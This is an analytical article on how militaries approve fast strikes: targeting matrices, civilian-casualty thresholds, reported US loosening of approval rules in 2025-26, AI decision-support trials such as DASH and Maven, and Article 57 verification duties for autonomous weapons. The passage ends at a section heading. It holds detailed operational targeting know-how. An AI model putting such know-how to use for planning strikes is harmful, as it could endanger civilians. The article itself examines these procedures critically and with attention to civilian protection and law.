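*Priority* is the target's rank among time-sensitive targets, which matters when two appear at once. *Target type or function* is the target's category, such as loaded ballistic missile launchers. *Desired effect* is what the commander wants done to the target. "Destroy" and "stop from firing for six hours" may require different weapons.

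The *approval authority* is the person who may approve an engagement. For launchers, this might be the air component commander, who then doesn't need to ask the joint force commander about each one. The approval authority can differ from row to row, so a commander might delegate approval widely for launchers but personally decide on enemy leaders.

The *acceptable risk level* is how much danger the commander will tolerate to hit this kind of target, and it guides the approver's decision. A high level for launchers might mean sending aircraft past air defences they would normally avoid.

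The guide calls the matrix "a tool, not a substitute" for understanding the guidance and rules of engagement behind it. A row for launchers may name an approver, but it has no space to explain why launchers matter or to list the exceptions. An officer who knows only the matrix can find out whom to call, but may not recognize a case the commander would have wanted to treat differently.

### The attack guidance matrix

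The U.S. Army uses another table, the attack guidance matrix, for high-payoff targets. These three rows come from the sample in its 2023 manual, with the remarks shortened:

| High-payoff target | When | How | Effect | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tor air defence system | As acquired | Drone | Destroy | Ground troops engage it and call in drone strikes as needed |
| Drone ground control station | Planned, 13:30 Zulu | Electromagnetic attack | Neutralize | Jam communications at H-1 |
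| Weapons-locating radar | Immediate | Aircraft that find targets and coordinate strikes | Destroy | Watch for a transmission, which triggers the attack |

The *high-payoff target* column holds the ranked list for the phase. The *when* column has three codes. "Planned" ties the attack to a schedule, and if too much time passes, the staff should track or reconfirm the target before the attack. "As acquired" means attacking targets as sensors detect them, in priority order if several appear together. "Immediate" puts a target ahead of everything except time-sensitive targets, even if aircraft have to break off an attack under way.

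The timing code can override a target's usual rank. Tor systems are in the top group of the Army's sample priority list, and the radars that locate opposing guns are in the group below. But in the sample matrix, the radar is "immediate" and the Tor only "as acquired", so a staff following both with only one aircraft available would send it to the radar.

*How* is the weapon or unit matched to the target, ideally with an alternative. *Effect* is the amount of damage required. "Destroy" means to damage the target beyond use or repair, and "neutralize" means to make it ineffective for a period. The U.S. Army wants the effect expressed in quantities, such as the number of systems to destroy or the hours of disruption, but its sample has only single words. The Joint Targeting School warns that people understand these words differently and that default values in artillery software add to the confusion.

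The last column, *Remarks*, lists conditions, which may include limits on ammunition or expected collateral damage, a requirement to coordinate with another unit, or an instruction not to attack the target if the enemy is withdrawing. Much of the commander's restraint is recorded in this column, and it is probably the easiest one to skip in a hurry.

The matrix has no column for approval, so an officer who learns from it that a radar deserves immediate attack may still need to find out who can order one. The Joint Targeting School describes a third table, the delivery standards matrix, that comes closer to serving as approval. It sets standards for a target's size, its activity, the accuracy of its location and the time of the report. The officer on duty mostly confirms that a high-payoff target meets these standards, and units then "automatically" engage it, so that decisions stay at the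 lowest possible level.

### Two launchers in a notional approval matrix

In this invented matrix, the type of target, its location and the expected civilian harm determine who approves a strike. The column headings show how many civilians the staff expects the strike to kill or injure.

| Target and location | None | 1 to 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded launcher, open country | Duty officer | Air component commander | Joint force commander |
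| Loaded launcher, town | Air component commander | Joint force commander | Defense secretary |
| Fuel truck, open country | Duty officer | Joint force commander | Defense secretary |
| Fuel truck, town | Air component commander | Joint force commander | Defense secretary |

The commander has delegated more authority to approve strikes on launchers than on fuel trucks because a launcher may fire within minutes. Strikes in towns need higher approval even when the staff expects no casualties, since people there move about and casualty estimates are less reliable.

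Suppose a drone crew finds a loaded launcher beside a farmhouse in open country. Analysts have watched the area for weeks and know a family of five lives in the house. They assume everyone is home and would be hurt, so they estimate five civilian casualties. The air component commander, who is in the same operations center, weighs the case and approves the strike six minutes later.

An hour later, another crew finds an identical launcher beside an identical farmhouse, but a grandmother also lives with this family. The estimate is six civilian casualties, so the request goes to the joint force commander, who is on a call with an allied government. The commander answers after 25 minutes, and by then the launcher has gone.

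The law, the rules of engagement and the military value of the target were the same in both cases. The estimates differed by one person, but they were not really precise enough to support that distinction. A child being at school or a neighbor visiting for lunch would change the true number by as much. This is a reason not to assume that a strike approved at a lower level is morally easier. It is not an argument against having a dividing line, since any line will separate some cases that are nearly alike.

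The staff in the second case could have looked for a smaller bomb or another angle of attack. If that had reduced the estimate to three, the air component commander could have approved the strike, and fewer people would have been in danger. But the staff could also have reached three by assuming that the grandmother was out, which would not have reduced the danger. The request would go to the same commander either way, so the commander should ask how the staff arrived at the estimate.

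### The civilian-harm threshold

Civilian-harm thresholds separate the columns of the approval matrix. US forces have called such a threshold a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". According to Alhurra, a US-funded Arabic-language broadcaster, approval of a US strike automatically moves up the chain of command if the calculated casualties exceed a threshold set by the president or the defense secretary. Analysts calculate the casualties with a standard method that covers blast, fragments and the risk to noncombatants. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) published the method in an instruction that has a separate passage on the method's limitations.

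A threshold determines who must decide on a strike, but not whether the strike is lawful or wise. In the notional matrix, a strike on a fuel truck that would injure two farmers falls below the higher threshold of six, yet it could be unlawful if the truck is nearly empty and the enemy has hundreds more. A strike expected to harm eight people could be lawful if it stops a chemical missile aimed at a city. In both cases, the approver must weigh the expected harm against the military advantage and look for ways to reduce the harm.

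Critics say that staffs come to treat the number as an allowance, and they have said the same about the thresholds that Israeli forces used in Gaza. An officer who handles dozens of requests a day will notice that those under the threshold go through quickly and those over it draw questions from superiors. The officer may gradually come to read "five or fewer goes to the air component commander" as "five is acceptable", though nobody has issued that order.

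A threshold for single strikes can also leave the total expected harm unreviewed. If the air component commander approves ten strikes, each with an estimate of five civilian casualties, the expected total is 50, and none of the ten requests has gone to the joint force commander. Senior commanders could review the running total as well as the large cases. Removing thresholds would not obviously be better, because a junior officer could then approve a strike expected to harm 20 people without anyone more senior having to review it.

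### Stating risk and moving authority down

Commanders state their tolerance for risk partly through thresholds and partly in words. A single entry such as "high" in the risk column could refer to the danger to aircrews, nearby friendly troops or civilians, or to the chance that the object isn't a launcher. A commander could accept a great deal of danger to aircrews but very little chance of misidentifying the target. Clearer guidance would separate these risks: "Accept the loss of a drone to hit a loaded launcher. Do not attack on one sensor's identification unless the missile is being raised to fire."

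The tension between speed and senior approval is greatest for targets that are both sensitive and time-sensitive. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* lists these as two subsets of targets that need special consideration. A launcher parked beside a dam might belong to both, so the need for speed would favor a junior approver even though the possible consequences favor a senior one.

Delegating approval authority to lower levels saves time, and the people there may know the area better. It also lets a force keep working when communications fail. But the force may lose a second review by people with more analysts, more legal advice and a view of the whole campaign. Commanders may also treat similar cases differently.

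Suppose sensors produce 100 reports of launchers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are ordinary trucks. If a duty officer can approve strikes, decisions take five minutes, and forces hit 70 launchers and mistakenly hit eight trucks. If a higher headquarters must approve them, decisions take 25 minutes. Forces then hit only two trucks, but they also hit only 40 launchers because half have left. Delegating approval to the duty officer therefore lets forces hit 30 more launchers, but they also hit six more trucks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the launchers would have hit and who was in the trucks. If the higher headquarters had only the same video as the duty officer, its longer review might catch no additional mistakes.

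These proportions vary between wars, so no single approval level is right for every war. The US-led coalition moved approval to lower levels of command during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, and US administrations have repeatedly changed the level required for strikes outside conventional battlefields.

### US changes in 2025 and 2026

Under the Obama administration in 2011 and 2012, seven decision-makers, including the president, had to agree to a drone strike in Yemen or Somalia, according to a leaked study described by CBS News. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved group, and one objection stopped the operation. The Biden administration used similar policies.

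In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that loosened this control. CBS News reported that it gave commanders more latitude over whom to target, which widens the set of permitted targets, and reduced oversight from above, which lowers the level of approval required. The Washington Post's Dan Lamothe reported that battlefield commanders could now carry out operations without high-level approvals that the previous administration had required. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* likewise described an end to case-by-case approval from Washington.

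The public evidence for the change comes almost entirely from unnamed officials. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reports that the Pentagon gave no official statement and referred reporters to a social media post in which Hegseth had replied "Correct" to the CBS News story. CBS News could confirm only that US Africa Command had received the directive.

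Air Force Times reported that senior officers could strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Washington decided in advance which groups to designate and left the decision about each strike to commanders. Adding a group to the list may therefore expand what commanders can approve alone. Trump had signed an order in January 2025 to designate drug cartels as terrorist organizations. Such a designation does not establish that a group's members are lawful targets under the law of armed conflict, so somebody still has to make that assessment.

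A senior defense official told CBS News that the faster process could weaken terrorist groups more quickly but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties.

The official record is better for the defence of US bases at home. On 8 December 2025 Hegseth signed new guidance on hostile drones, which the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* summarizes. Commanders may now act beyond an installation's fence line, and unauthorized surveillance can count as a threat. The department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria", to give commanders more flexibility. Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own installations, and these are presumably more specific than the department's guidance. The guidance covers base defence in peacetime, however, so it is limited evidence of how strikes abroad are governed.

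Hegseth had told senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", as Just Security reported. On 2 March 2026, two days into the Iran war, he told reporters that US forces were fighting with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". The rules for the war are not public. His remarks are evidence of what he wanted, but they do not show which limits changed, or whether by "authorities" he meant permitted targets, levels of approval or both.

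That uncertainty affects the debate over the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. Iranian officials said it killed about 175 civilians, most of them children. Savage reported that a preliminary US investigation found the United States responsible, and that the strike relied on outdated intelligence that nobody had double-checked. The school building had been part of the neighboring military base before it was converted to civilian use. A looser standard for verifying targets could have contributed, but there is no way to tell without the rules or the full investigation. The strike's timing also suggests that the target was planned in advance, so the case is weak evidence about fast approvals.

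Cuts to the staff who inform approvers are better documented. The Pentagon's civilian-harm program placed people in regional commands to study civilian life around possible targets, and some of them challenged proposed strikes. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that Hegseth asked commanders in early 2025 about cutting or ending the program. None chose to end it, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The program still shrank from a little under 200 people to about two dozen. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff.

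A matrix can still name the same approver after such a cut, but the approver knows less about who is near the target. On 26 May 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told his forces to distinguish between fighters and civilians "at every echelon", from the campaign plan to the single tactical decision, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). His headquarters had earlier said it needed at least nine civilian-harm staff to function, but it had only one when the war with Iran began.

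## What remains to be decided during a fast engagement

After commanders have set the priorities and rules and decided who can approve an engagement, the people on duty still have to work out what is happening at one place over the next few minutes. A hypothetical engagement, with made-up timings, shows how the work is divided.

### A launcher that stays for 20 minutes

A truck carrying a ballistic missile pulls off a road in open country and parks beside some trees. It will drive away in 20 minutes, though the attackers don't know that. A drone's camera detects it as it stops. The commander has ranked loaded launchers above all planned targets. He also lets the duty officer approve a strike on a loaded launcher in open country if the staff expects no civilian casualties. Two aircraft with suitable bombs are already in the air.

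| Step | Invented time | What commanders had settled | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 2 minutes | Where to search and what to look for | Whether this shape deserves a closer look |
| Fix | 4 minutes | What evidence a positive identification needs | Whether it is a launcher, whether it is loaded and exactly where it is |
| Target | 5 minutes | The priority, the permitted force and the approver | Who is nearby, whether the priority still holds and whether to attack |
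| Engage | 6 minutes | Who may call off the attack, and on what grounds | Whether the truck is still there, and whether anything has changed |

Tracking goes on throughout, and assessment follows the strike. The bombs land 17 minutes after the truck stops, with three minutes to spare.

Without the guidance, the duty officer has to ask whether the launcher matters more than the aircraft's planned target, and waits 8 minutes for a ruling. Finding someone with the authority to approve the strike takes another 12. These delays bring the total to 37 minutes, so the bombs would land 17 minutes after the launcher had left.

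Faster sensors and aircraft couldn't make up for this, because the two waits alone last as long as the launcher stays in place. It also wouldn't be enough for the commander to settle only one of the two matters in advance. The strike would take 29 minutes with only the priority settled and 25 minutes with only the approval settled.

The guidance therefore saves 20 minutes of waiting and coordination, but the staff takes four minutes to fix the target in both versions. With guidance, the drone can be over the right road and analysts can know which features to check, but someone still has to see whether those features are there.

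### Five judgments about one truck

From above, a long truck with a cylinder on its back might be a launcher, a water tanker or a decoy. Staffs can list the distinguishing features in advance, such as the number of axles and the arm that raises the missile, but an analyst has to decide whether a blurred image shows an arm. Software can suggest an answer, often with a confidence score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting* that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that one trained on winter or European scenes may perform badly in a desert. An analyst who sees a score of 95 percent therefore has to judge both what the image shows and how far to trust the score.

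The launcher truck must also still be there when the bombs arrive. If cloud blocks the camera for 90 seconds, the launcher could drive several hundred metres. If a similar truck is beside the trees when the view returns, the drone crew must either accept it as the launcher or fix the target again.

Nobody knows how long the launcher will stay, so each check increases the risk that it will leave before it can be struck. Suppose earlier launchers stayed between 10 and 30 minutes, with every length of stay equally likely. When the truck stops, there is a 65 percent chance that it will still be there 17 minutes later. Bringing in a second sensor might add three minutes and lower that chance to 50 percent. The delay is worthwhile only if the second sensor would remove enough doubt, which depends on how good the first image was.

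Who is near the target can change after a strike is approved. The duty officer approves the strike at minute 11, when the camera shows nobody close to the truck. At minute 15, a tractor turns onto the track beside the trees, and the launcher will leave in five minutes. If the strike would now probably hurt the tractor driver, the approval no longer covers it, because under the notional matrix the air component commander must decide on any strike in open country with expected casualties. Even before the tractor arrived, the camera gave only limited evidence that nobody was there, since it might not show a farmworker asleep under the trees.

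The truck's ranking may have gone out of date since the commander issued it, and images of the truck can't show whether it has. A strike can also have political consequences that the ranking leaves out. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike lawfully and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Summers argues that no fixed rule resolves the policy adviser's question. A lawful strike might divide a coalition or turn a local community against the force that relies on it for intelligence. Guidance can cover sensitivities that planners foresaw, but probably not recent changes, such as a peace delegation's decision an hour ago to take the same road as the truck.

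Calling off the attack is a separate judgment because the aircraft hold their fire until the attack is approved, but after that they will attack unless someone stops them. An analyst who notices the tractor at minute 15 has about two minutes to interrupt a process that several more senior people have already agreed to. Commanders can make this easier by deciding beforehand that anyone watching may stop an attack, but the analyst still has to notice the tractor during the engagement.

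### Applying, filling and departing from guidance

The person on duty applies a rule by checking the facts against a condition the commander wrote. If the rules don't cover the case, or their wording can be read two ways, that person has to work out what the commander would want. Departing from guidance means not following a rule that clearly covers the case.

Suppose a rule requires two kinds of sensor to show a missile before anyone requests a strike. The drone's camera shows a missile, but the radar image is unclear. Under the rule, the drone crew reports an unconfirmed launcher and keeps watching. Somebody still has to judge whether the radar image is clear, but the crew doesn't have to decide how much evidence is enough.

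The guidance leaves a gap when the drone finds a crane lifting a missile from a supply truck onto an empty launcher. The commander gave top priority to "loaded launchers". This one will be loaded in a few minutes, and the commander's purpose was to stop missiles from being fired, so the operations cell could reasonably treat the truck and launcher as a loaded launcher. It could also read "loaded" strictly and ask for a ruling, which is safer if there is time. As with the fishing boat, the cell may interpret the entry but not extend it, and officers could disagree about which they were doing here.

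The duty officer may also have to decide whether to depart from clear guidance. Suppose a launcher is loaded and the guidance requires the staff to divert the nearest aircraft to it, but the only aircraft within reach are protecting a patrol under heavy fire. The officer judges that the air component commander wouldn't want the rule followed in this case, leaves the aircraft with the patrol, and immediately tells the commander.

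The US Joint Chiefs of Staff call their targeting publication authoritative, but commanders may set it aside when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. This permission applies only to doctrine and only to commanders. A duty officer who sets aside an order has to get the agreement of whoever issued it or be ready to answer for the decision.

An officer who departs from the guidance by holding fire may miss an opportunity, and a launcher left intact may go on to kill people. Exceeding a limit on force removes protection that the commander meant someone to have. It therefore makes sense to let junior officers hold fire on their own judgment, but to send any request to exceed a limit back to the person who set it.

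The three are easy to confuse, and people sometimes confuse them on purpose. If the guidance lets the duty officer approve strikes in "open country", an officer in a hurry might decide that a place with four houses and a shop still qualifies. The officer could be filling a gap in the guidance in good faith, or departing from it and calling that gap-filling. A reviewer could later tell which if a log recorded the rule the officer relied on and how the officer interpreted it.

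### How much faster software makes the decisions

Much of the public evidence on the speed of these decisions comes from experiments the US Air Force has run since 2025. In each two-week event, software developers build decision-support tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks, try the tools in simulated combat. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team leads the series, with the Air Force Research Laboratory among its partners. Most of the events are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

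The first DASH sprint, in April 2025, tested how well battle managers could work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something that had appeared. The actions included rescue and resupply as well as attack. The battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with new software, whose recommendations had to respect limits such as the rules of engagement. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reported that average decision time fell to about a seventh of the unaided time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate. Since the unaided scenario always came first, practice may account for part of the gain.

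The second experiment in the summer of 2025 tested weapon selection, which is part of the "target" step. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said the software took about eight seconds and the human operators about 16 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options and the operators three, but not all ten were workable. In Claude's example, the software matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud.

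The software was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is compatible with Claude's account, but at equal accuracy, a larger set of options contains more bad ones. If a third of all options are bad, a team has to catch ten bad ones in a set of 30, compared with one in a human team's set of three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Spending ten seconds on each would take a person 50 minutes per problem, so in practice people must rely on the software to rank the solutions.

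Unaided people don't set a very high standard, however. The third experiment, in September 2025, tested fuller plans that included routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that humans typically took around 19 minutes and that only 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best software reached 97 percent. Comparing the best software with typical human performance probably overstates the usual difference. The organizers also added weather effects by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them, so the experiment only partly tested the problem in Claude's example.

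In May 2026 a larger experiment joined all three tasks into one sequence. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in about that time (Henley, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). That is roughly 8 to 12 minutes each, though the team had also had a week's practice. The team's director told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and early trends mirrored the previous results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

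A later DASH event, covered that September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), came closer to testing what happens when guidance stops fitting the situation. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working. Henley gives no figures for speed or accuracy, so the account doesn't show how well the crew or the software coped with the changes.

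These results suggest that software could considerably shorten the launcher strike's "target" step. If that step fell from five minutes to one, the strike would take 13 minutes instead of 17 with advance guidance. Without guidance, it would take 33 minutes instead of 37, and the launcher would still be gone, because faster planning doesn't shorten the wait for someone else's authority. The May 2026 experiment had this limit too. Battle managers can't order space or cyber attacks themselves, so they prepared options for a commander who could.

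The second experiment also began with a target that somebody had already identified, so it did not measure how quickly or reliably people can tell a launcher from a water tanker.

### Maven and the size of the staff

Software saves the most time on facts that a force already has but keeps in different places. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four missiles of a certain type. A squadron has two free pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. A database that lists the pilots' qualifications would save somebody from having to call the squadron to ask whether they are certified to use that missile, but it would have no information about the tractor driver.

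The best-known US system for gathering such facts is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the aircraft and weapons within reach, order the strike and watch the result. A senior Pentagon official said this work previously took eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections between them by hand.

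The most quoted measure of Maven's effect is a staffing comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024). It reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people, could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled time-critical targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study, written for a research center at Georgetown University, drew on interviews and a visit to one exercise in June 2023. It was meant to explain how the corps developed the system, not to measure performance.

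The two cells' conditions also differed, since the 2003 cell was at war while the corps was running exercises that began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco doesn't define "performance" or compare how often the two cells misidentified a target. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the head of the US agency that then ran part of the Maven program as saying that the 20-person team could even exceed the earlier performance, but he was describing the same comparison, so his remark adds little independent evidence.

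A smaller figure comes from Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, which relayed The Economist's account of a classified study. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said that the system let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. Both figures could be right, because planning a whole war and striking urgent targets are different jobs, but a hundredfold reduction in one cell's staff is a poor guide to the reductions Maven allows elsewhere.

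CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before, but cites no source for the earlier capacity. The total also isn't enough to show how much time was spent on each decision. A single team handling every target would have had almost no time to think, while 100 teams working in parallel would have had about 2 hours and 24 minutes per target.

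### More checking or more strikes

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before these tools, people spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it. Suppose a team has 100 minutes, split that way, for one target, and software cuts the data gathering from 97 minutes to ten. In the same 100 minutes, the team could then analyze that target for 90 minutes, or gather data on seven targets and analyze each for three minutes.

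Most of what officers have said about the tools suggests using them to handle more targets. Sochia described the benefit as five or more additional taskings, rather than a better look at the first. After the second DASH experiment, the director of the Air Force team welcomed the chance to carry out several kill chains at once. Army leaders hoped that Maven would help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, according to Probasco. Those include decisions to dismiss a target, so not all of them would lead to strikes. Still, a cell of 20 people making all 1,000 by itself would have an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

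Some evidence points the other way. The research laboratory's lead scientist for the later 2026 experiment said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources, which the operator could use to check the scene more carefully. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But it bases this claim on features that let people validate the software's labels, and the existence of those features doesn't show how carefully people use them.

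Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco support wider use of these systems but warn that commanders who see software assemble information in seconds may underestimate how many people, and how much time, a difficult judgment still needs. Officers may also check less themselves if they believe the software has already cross-checked everything. In principle the same software makes checking easier, but whether officers do it depends largely on whether commanders require it and leave enough staff to do it.

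Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also propose speeding up scheduling so that some targets could be handled without dynamic targeting. Planners now lock the prioritized target list 36 hours before the aircraft fly, largely because a late addition forces changes throughout the schedule. Software could work out those changes quickly, much as delivery companies reroute their vans when an urgent parcel arrives. If a headquarters were discovered 20 hours before the flights, it could then go through deliberate planning. A launcher that stays in place for only 20 minutes would still need dynamic targeting.

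For the launcher, cutting the "target" step to one minute increases the slack from three minutes to seven. The drone crew could use the extra four minutes to watch the track for tractors, or the operations cell could send the aircraft to another target sooner. The published results of the Air Force experiments cover the speed, number and quality of the options, but not how long people spent checking them. Forces could find out how they use the saved time by logging how long approvers spend on each recommendation, how many they reject and how many attacks they call off after approval.

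## Whether the law lets a strike be judged in advance

A commander gains little from deciding early if the law requires someone to judge the whole strike again once the target appears. The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. Lawyers agree that people can start on the precautions it requires long before an attack, but disagree about which ones they can finish early. They disagree most about autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

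### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. It then places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. And they must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. Attackers must also give warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

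The treaty does not define who counts as planning or deciding on an attack. At the drafting conference, Switzerland and Austria argued that only high commands could realistically carry out these duties. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026) finds that most states now take a broader view. Under the British military manual, responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The test is whether a person has any discretion over how the attack is carried out.

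By that test, several people share the duty in a fast engagement. The commander who ranked launchers helped plan the strike, the duty officer who approves it decides on it, and a drone crew allowed to hold fire has some discretion too. The commander therefore keeps part of the duty even after delegating approval, and the duty officer can't treat the commander's ranking as verification.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. The rule requires effort rather than success, since the conference rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified targets correctly. A crew that does everything feasible and still hits a water tanker has not broken this rule. Military considerations include the danger to troops who would have to gather more information, and competing demands on scarce sensors.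 A staff with five minutes need not do everything it could do in five days, but it should use a second drone if one is overhead and not needed for anything else.

States differ on how sure an attacker must be. Suppose an analyst is 60 percent sure that a truck is a launcher. That might meet the standard in Norway's manual, which requires a target to be "more likely than not" lawful, but probably not that of France or Spain, which require "reasonable certainty". Under the British manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Sari thinks that no fixed threshold can work, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on how much the strike would gain and how much harm a mistake would do. Two allied officers could therefore apply the same target criteria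 to the same image and reach different legal conclusions.

Under a separate paragraph, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is unlawful or specially protected, or that the strike would be disproportionate. According to an official commentary of 1973, people launching an attack needed duties of their own because earlier observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly. The tractor that turned onto the track at minute 15 is an example of such a change.

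Unlike the duty to verify, which requires people to look for information, the duty to cancel depends on what comes to light, so it is of little use unless someone is watching and able to intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes from this duty that instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". That seems right, because the treaty would hardly need a duty to cancel if early instructions could be enough.

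### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the Protocol. They are bound instead by customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law. In the ICRC's study of customary law, Rule 14 prohibits disproportionate attacks and Rules 15 to 21 set out the precautions. These include the duties to verify targets (Rule 16), assess proportionality (Rule 18) and cancel or suspend attacks (Rule 19).

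The ICRC can't make a rule customary law by listing it as one, so the practice of states outside the treaty matters. The United States is one of those states, and its Defense Department's law-of-war manual tells attackers to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a proposed target and to confirm that the object they attack is the one they intended. A US officer and a British officer in the same operations center therefore have much the same duty to verify a target, even if they disagree about how much doubt should stop a strike.

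### Sari's argument

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, asks when an attacker has finished verifying a target that a weapon selects for itself.

Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker gathers information about what is there, assesses how reliable that information is, decides whether the thing is a lawful target (legal characterization), and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one to which those findings apply (individuation). The treaty expressly states only the legal part. Sari derives the others from the meaning of "verify", the drafting history and national military manuals.

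He next argues that the duty applies to the particular person or object under attack, because Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked". He points out that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting an object on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty. The British manual requires constant review of such lists, since a headquarters may stop being a military objective once the unit inside has moved out.

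Sari also relies on court judgments. In the *Strugar* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target, found none, and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeals judges insisted on examining specific incidents and refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful. Both were criminal cases over attacks on civilians, so they are only indirect evidence about the duty to take precautions. Still, if an attacker cannot establish an object's status from its location, it is hard to see how the object's category alone could be enough.

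Sari concludes from this that people can characterize a category of target early but cannot individuate a target until someone or something selects an object, because before then there is nothing to individuate. This is uncontroversial for a strike run by people. The commander judges launchers as a category, and the drone crew and duty officer judge the particular truck beside the trees.

An autonomous weapon removes the second group of people. Under the definition now being discussed in Geneva, a weapon counts as autonomous only if its user has not picked the particular object to be struck. Part of the duty to verify is therefore still unfinished when the user activates the weapon, and the weapon or a person has to complete it later.

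One possible reply is that a user who has done everything feasible before launch, and can do nothing afterwards, has arguably met a duty of effort. But this user chose a weapon that ruled out later checks, so the reply works only if no available alternative would have allowed them. The ICRC, which disagrees with Sari on much else, holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have made feasible.

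### Where each part of verification happens

To find out who normally completes the duty, Sari maps the four parts onto NATO's two targeting processes:

| Part of verification | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Discovering and developing the target | Find and fix |
| Assessing reliability | Quality control of the intelligence | No separate step |
| Legal characterization | Validation, with a second check when the commander approves the list | The "target" step |
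| Individuation | Positive identification just before the attack | From the fix step on, with tracking to keep it current |

No single step in either process fulfills the whole duty. In deliberate targeting, a board at headquarters validates a file, perhaps weeks before the strike, and positive identification later confirms that the object in front of the aircraft is the target in the file. In dynamic targeting, one cell often completes all the steps within minutes. Tracking has a legal purpose as well as a practical one, because the identification made at the fix step holds only while somebody keeps sight of the target. The Norwegian manual requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of them.

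The right-hand column has a gap because Sari names no counterpart in dynamic targeting to quality control, the stage at which staff test how good the intelligence is. People still have to do this while they fix the target or decide whether to approve the strike, but without a step of its own, it is probably the easiest part to skip. To reduce that risk, a commander's advance guidance could follow Denmark's approach and require several types of information, preferably independent of each other, before anyone can request a strike.

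### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

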